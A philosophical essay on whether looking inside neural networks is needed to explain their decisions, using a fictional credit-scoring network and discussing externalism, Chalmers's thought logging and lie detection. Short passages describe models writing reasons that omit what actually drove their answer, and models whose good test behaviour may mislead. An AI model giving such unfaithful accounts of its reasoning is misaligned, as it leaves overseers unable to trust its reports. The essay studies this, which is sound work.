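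A network's weights alone cannot determine what a state is about, as Network A shows. Suppose a bank feeds it two facts about an applicant, whether she paid late last year and whether she paid late this year. Someone else connects an exact copy to sensors on a front door and a back door. When h2 is 1, it means that the applicant paid late in both years in the bank's network, and that both doors are open in the other. The weights and activations are identical, so the difference in meaning must come from something outside them.

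The training history doesn't always settle what the number represents either. Suppose the human assessors scored everyone from one district 100 points too low, and SmartCredit learned to do the same. It gives an applicant from that district 550 when her record deserves 650. That number is wrong if it represents her creditworthiness, but right if it represents the score a human assessor would have given. Kripke's "nearly all" allows for stray errors, like the pyrite, but this error is consistent, and the assessors' scores were the only ones the network received. The bank uses the number to decide who gets money, which favours reading it as creditworthiness.

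The third premise is plausible if it means that outside factors are needed to determine content, but much less plausible if it means that they are sufficient. Cappelen and Dever allow that a system's internal state "may do some of the work", which limits how strong the conclusion can be.

### Outputs as mere evidence

Cappelen and Dever assume that the outputs of AI systems have the contents they seem to have, and ask what gives them those contents. Someone could avoid this question by denying that SmartCredit's outputs have any content. Tree rings are evidence of a tree's age, but they aren't a statement about it. The bank could likewise treat a score of 550 as a sign that an applicant will probably default, and check how reliable such scores have been, without assuming that the score has any content.

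Their objection to the evidence-only view concerns adversarial images, which are pictures altered, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a network misclassifies them. In a well-known example from 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues took a photograph that a network had classified as a panda with 57.7% confidence. They changed the pixels slightly, and the network classified the result as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

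A network that labels an altered picture of a panda "gibbon" seems to have made a mistake, but the evidence-only view has difficulty saying what the mistake is. A tree that grows no ring in a dry year can mislead someone who counts its rings, but the tree has not got anything wrong. Similarly, if "gibbon" is only a sign, it is a sign of whatever regularly produces it, which includes both gibbons and suitably altered pandas, so the altered panda fits the sign. The output is an error only if it means that the picture shows a gibbon.

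A defender of the evidence-only view can answer that the engineers wanted the network to recognise gibbons, and that it failed, just as a thermometer in direct sunlight fails to show the air temperature. This explains the error without giving the network any content of its own. But it relies on the engineers' purpose, which is the kind of outside factor an externalist would use to explain content, so the two views differ little for a simple detector.

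They still disagree sharply on Lucie's question about the considerations inside SmartCredit. If nothing inside it has content, it contains no considerations, and she can only ask which inputs changed the number.

Adversarial images also give some reason to look inside. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures until a network misclassified them, labelled them with the network's wrong answers, and trained a new network on these pictures alone. The new network did well on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures, so the alterations must have contained patterns that people cannot see but that do predict the labels. To explain why a network classified the panda as a gibbon, we have to find out which pattern it used, and we cannot learn that from a theory of what "gibbon" means.

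### From unnecessary to irrelevant

The fourth premise is hard to dispute. Lucie needs no neuroscience to explain that she took an umbrella because she thought it would rain. People gave each other reasons for thousands of years before anyone knew what neurons were.

This shows that knowledge of the network's internals is unnecessary for giving reasons. The conclusion depends on the stronger claim that such knowledge is irrelevant to finding them. Cappelen and Dever call the step from the first claim to the second "exceedingly tempting", which is weaker than saying they have proved it.

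The step is not valid in general, because knowledge that people can usually do without may still settle a disputed case. A driver can explain that the car stopped because she braked, without knowing anything about hydraulics. Hydraulics becomes relevant when she brakes and the car doesn't stop, or when a passenger insists that the car stopped because it ran out of petrol.

Explanations by reasons also make a claim about causes, as Donald Davidson argued in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). A person can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, without having done it for that reason. For example, a loan officer knows that an applicant has paid late several times, and he also dislikes the applicant's accent. He rejects the application and cites the late payments. They are a good reason to reject it, but they are his reason only if they caused him to reject it.

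The same distinction applies to SmartCredit. Late payments are in Lucie's file, and they would justify a lower score. Whether they lowered it depends on what happened during the calculation. The calculation might have left them out and subtracted points for the French film fans instead. A person can say that the late payments counted without mentioning neurons, but what happened among the neurons determines whether that statement is true.

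*Making AI Intelligible* acknowledges in a footnote that its second premise, that reasons have content, is controversial. Some philosophers hold that reasons are facts. On their view, the reason for rejecting Lucie would be the late payments themselves, from her early twenties, which are not about anything. Dropping the premise would remove externalism from the argument, because a past event doesn't need a theory of meaning. But it would not settle which of the many facts about Lucie made a difference.

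### Causes inside, content outside

A supporter of the internal view can therefore accept externalism about what h2 represents while holding that its causal role is in the network. The history of network A and the wires leading into it determine whether h2 stands for late payments or open doors, but h2 lowers the output by the same amount in both cases. Researchers can find this causal role without agreeing on what h2 is about.

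The division creates a difficulty that philosophers of mind have debated since the 1980s. Two networks with the same weights respond to the same inputs in the same way, whatever their histories. If history determines content, the two networks can differ in content and still produce the same outputs. It is then hard to see how content could explain an output, because the weights and activations seem to explain it fully.

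Fred Dretske proposed an answer in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), distinguishing the cause that triggers an event from the cause that set up the connection between the trigger and its effect. A drop in room temperature triggers a thermostat to switch on the heating, and it has this effect because an electrician wired the thermostat to the boiler. Suppose Lucie's late payments activate a group of neurons in SmartCredit that lowers her score. Her late payments are the trigger. The group lowers the score because people who paid late in the training cases tended to have low scores, and the algorithm adjusted the weights accordingly.

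On this account, what the neurons stand for does have an effect, because it shaped the network's present connections during training. The explanation needs both the history that Cappelen and Dever emphasise and evidence that such a group of neurons exists, that late payments activate it and that it lowers the score. A network can carry information that it was never trained to use, as in neuron h3, and the training data alone would not show that h3 was idle.

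### What people know about their own reasons

People are also less successful at giving reasons without neuroscience than the argument suggests. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people misidentified the causes of their own behaviour. In one, passers-by chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

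Nisbett and Wilson thought that people asked to explain their own behavior often judge what would be a plausible cause instead of observing the actual cause. Observers who only hear a description of the situation tend to give the same answers as the participants.

Language models can behave much the same way. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Chalmers (2025) cites work by Miles Turpin and colleagues on the reasoning that models write out before they answer. In one of their tests, the worked examples in the prompt always had "A" as the correct option. This made models more likely to choose "A" on the next question, but the reasons they wrote hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

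These findings weaken the argument from human practice, since a practice in which people often name the wrong cause is a poor model for explaining loan decisions. But they do not show that only internal methods can find the right cause. Both studies used external methods. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect of position by comparing choices across many people, without examining their brains, and Turpin and colleagues changed the prompt. An internal method has an advantage mainly when nobody has thought of the factor to vary.

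### One standard for people and machines?

If people's reports of their own reasons are unreliable, demanding more of machines may seem unfair. John Zerilli and three colleagues argued this in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). They suspected that critics of opaque algorithms overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. When a judge or a loan officer justifies a decision, people expect reasons in terms of beliefs and aims, not brain activity. Zerilli and his colleagues think that decision tools should have to meet the same standard, and that explanations of this kind are preferable to descriptions of a tool's architecture.

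They describe the standard using Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance. Someone takes this stance towards a chess computer when she predicts its moves by assuming that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are. Her predictions may be accurate even if the computer contains nothing resembling a wish.

Under the proposal, an explanation such as "the system regards people with late payments as risky" could fit all of SmartCredit's recorded outputs and still be false of Lucie's case, for the reason Davidson gave. There is often no alternative to accepting such a statement from a human officer, but the bank can rerun SmartCredit's calculation as often as it likes, changing one state at a time.

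In *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022), Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied to Zerilli and his colleagues that a double standard is right in some situations, such as automated transport. After a crash, investigators may be satisfied when a human driver says that she mistook a white lorry for the sky. If a self-driving car makes that mistake, thousands of other cars with the same software may repeat it, so the engineers have to find the fault and remove it. They can't work out what to change just from knowing that the car mistook the lorry for the sky.

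*Explainable AI Lacks Regulative Reasons* (Peters, 2023) describes another difference between human and AI explanations. When people give a reason for a decision, they often then try to live up to it. A loan officer who tells Lucie that late payments count against her has a motive to treat the next late payer the same way, because others can accuse him of inconsistency if he doesn't. His statement becomes more accurate partly because he made it. Generating a chart with LIME does not make the network more likely to behave as the chart describes. Peters warns that such charts may mislead people, who are used to explanations that commit the speaker to acting on them.

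This is the best answer to the claim that humans and machines are equally opaque, because it gives a reason to take human explanations more seriously even though the causes of human decisions are hidden. It may apply less to newer language models than to SmartCredit. The honesty training of Claude Haiku 4.5 suggests that what engineers train a model to write about its principles can influence what it does, though this is still different from a person correcting himself because he has given his word.

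### Interpretability as a means to something else

Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) reaches a conclusion similar to Cappelen and Dever's without relying on a theory of meaning. She argues that "interpretable" and related words have no precise sense when applied to algorithms, so nobody can judge whether a technical proposal has achieved interpretability. She also argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as a justified decision or the absence of discrimination. Treating interpretability as the problem then hides other solutions. Someone worried that SmartCredit treats women unfairly could compare its results for men and women, examine the training data, or change the rules for using the score.

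Krishnan is right about many of the motives for looking inside neural networks. The case for testing medical systems by their results rests on a similar idea. Her complaint about vagueness applies less to the internal explanations in current research than to the general talk of interpretability she criticised. For example, a claim that six neurons are necessary and nearly sufficient for a behaviour, with stated thresholds, is specific enough to be proved wrong.

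Her advice to start from the purpose also supports internal research when the purpose is to check a model whose good behaviour in tests may be misleading. The alternatives that work against discrimination are not available for that purpose.

### When the method matters

Grzankowski (2024), in *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*, defends research on the inside of networks on the more basic ground that whether a system is intelligent depends on how it produces its answers. He argues that researchers therefore have to find out what its activations represent and which algorithms it carries out. He criticizes an article in which Microsoft engineers assessed the intelligence of GPT-4 by giving it a wide range of tasks. He values their work but calls the method "wrongheaded".

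The philosopher Ned Block described the classic case for this view in 1981. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and replies by looking up the next line. The machine replies as well as a person does, but it understands nothing.

This kind of table is also a problem for the externalist argument. Suppose the bank replaces SmartCredit with an impossibly large table of the scores SmartCredit would give to every possible application. The outputs are the same, the bank uses them in the same way, and they still derive from the same old cases through SmartCredit. An externalist therefore has good reason to say that 550 means what it meant before. But the bank doesn't weigh any considerations against each other when it looks up Lucie's score, and neither does the table. If the two systems differ in whether anything counted for or against her, the difference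 is in how they work.

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, make a more practical case. They object that most explainable AI divides the task into small pieces and never shows how a trained system works as a whole. They think society needs to know this for safety, and that mechanistic interpretability is the way to find out. Their argument concerns engineers and regulators more than rejected applicants, and it is compatible with everything Cappelen and Dever hold about content.

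### Beliefs and goals in a network

Chalmers goes furthest towards combining the two sides. He wants interpretability research to look for propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, wanting or intending that something is the case. He argues that a list of active concepts is not enough, because "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether a system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The attitude matters too, because a system that believes banks often deny loans to a certain group differs greatly from one that has this as its goal.

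His long-term aim is a system for "thought logging", which would use computational facts about an AI system, and facts about its surroundings where necessary, to list the system's attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgment with 80% confidence that a certain queen move wins, then the goal of making that move. An extended version, "reason logging", would add links from earlier attitudes to the later ones they helped produce. For SmartCredit, such a log would answer Lucie's third question, about the considerations that led to her score.

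Writing the log requires a theory of what gives an internal state its content. Chalmers finds two ideas, information and use, in most such theories. According to the first, a state represents cats if it is active when there are cats. According to the second, a state represents cats if it leads the system to do things directed at cats, such as talking about them. He thinks a full theory will probably need both, since information works well for perception and use works well for abstract concepts such as addition.

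Interpretability researchers already use probes to test what information a network carries and interventions to test whether the network uses it. Chalmers discusses a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on the moves of the board game Othello. The researchers trained probes to read from the activations which squares held black or white tiles. They then changed the activations so that a square the probes had read as black would read as white. The network then produced moves that suited a white tile there, which is evidence that it had been using a representation of the board.

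The experiment bears on the externalist argument. The pattern counts as being about Othello because the moves came from that game, and a network trained on a different game with the same structure could have the same activations. But researchers learned whether the network keeps track of the board or relies on some shortcut for guessing moves by examining the network's internals, because the training records do not show this.

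Chalmers also answers the externalist objection, which he illustrates with Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet where the liquid in rivers and taps looks and tastes like water but is another substance, XYZ. When a person on Earth and her double on Twin Earth say "water", they refer to different things, even if their brains are alike in every relevant way. If that is right, inspecting a system's internal states alone cannot reveal everything it believes.

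He offers three ways to deal with this:

- Researchers can include facts about the environment in the evidence. This may be difficult if they do not know which facts matter. A bank that has kept its training data is better placed than most.
- They can restrict themselves to narrow content, the part of a state's content that depends only on what is inside. Chalmers believes that all mental states have such a part, though many externalists would disagree.
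- They can combine the two, using outside facts where they have them and a description elsewhere. "The clear liquid around here" does nearly everything in an explanation that "water" would do.

The first reply is enough for most practical purposes, since hardly anyone who studies a network refuses to consider its training data. It also shows that externalism excludes little, because the theory rules out reading content from the weights alone but allows experiments that use the weights together with the network's history.

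Current methods fall well short of a thought log. In one experiment that Chalmers describes, researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, as if it had acquired a new belief. But when a prompt began by mentioning a tower in Rome, the model did not supply the name, although a person who believed the Eiffel Tower was there could have done so.

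Combining concepts into a proposition is another obstacle. If a text says that Greg lives in Italy and Anna lives in Spain, the same concepts would be active if the two had swapped homes. Jiahai Feng and colleagues made some progress in 2024 with probes that detect which name goes with which country, but only for a small set of relations they had chosen in advance. None of these methods distinguishes goals from beliefs in general, and Chalmers expects the project to take decades.

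Some philosophers would object that a network has no beliefs to log. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that this dispute affects lie detection. One common strategy is to identify what a model believes from its internal states and compare that with what it writes. A lie in the ordinary sense requires a belief, an intention to deceive and the ability to make an assertion, and it is controversial whether models have any of these. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) checks language models against several theories of representation and rejects some sceptical arguments, but treats it as a separate question whether models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires involve.

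Chalmers would avoid the dispute by defining looser counterparts of belief and desire that don't require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of reaching 70. Such states are enough for predicting what a system will do, but it is less clear that they are enough for having reasons. The temperature explains why a thermostat switches on the heating, but few people would say that the thermostat had considered the temperature.

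### From content to minds

In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Cappelen and Dever argue that advanced language models such as ChatGPT have beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions, a much bolder claim than the one they defended in 2021. They start from everyday observations, for instance that ChatGPT answers questions, and reason that answering a question takes some knowledge and that knowledge involves belief. They distrust arguments that start from how a model works and conclude that it is "just" a predictor of the next word.

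*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls that kind of argument the Redescription Fallacy. Describing a piano as hammers hitting strings does not show that it cannot produce harmony, and describing the brain as firing neurons does not show that it cannot think. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) finds that two common arguments against minds in language models are not decisive.

The fallacy concerns what a low-level description can rule out. It does not support the idea that the machinery is irrelevant, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* recommends experiments on models' internals to help settle questions that behaviour leaves open. Block's machine would also pass the test of answering questions, so Grzankowski's objection applies more directly to this later argument than to the earlier one.

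Even if ChatGPT has beliefs, the example of the shoppers and their stockings suggests that asking it for its reasons would not be a reliable way to learn them. SmartCredit cannot answer questions at all, so Lucie would still depend on the bank. To answer her third question, the bank would have to show by intervention that some group of neurons lowered her score, and use the training data to work out what the group responds to. Cappelen and Dever are right that the intervention alone would give her a cause with no meaning. But if the bank only worked out what the neurons respond to, it would give her a consideration that may not have affected her score. Neither step would show that it was fair to count that consideration against her.

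The two steps might also end in something that nobody can put into words. At the close of *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever speculate that language models may have contents for which people have no concepts. The same could be true of SmartCredit, whose training rewarded accurate scores rather than categories that a bank employee would recognise. The number 13,483 might then stand for a real property of applicants and have helped to lower Lucie's score, without giving her a reason she could understand or dispute.
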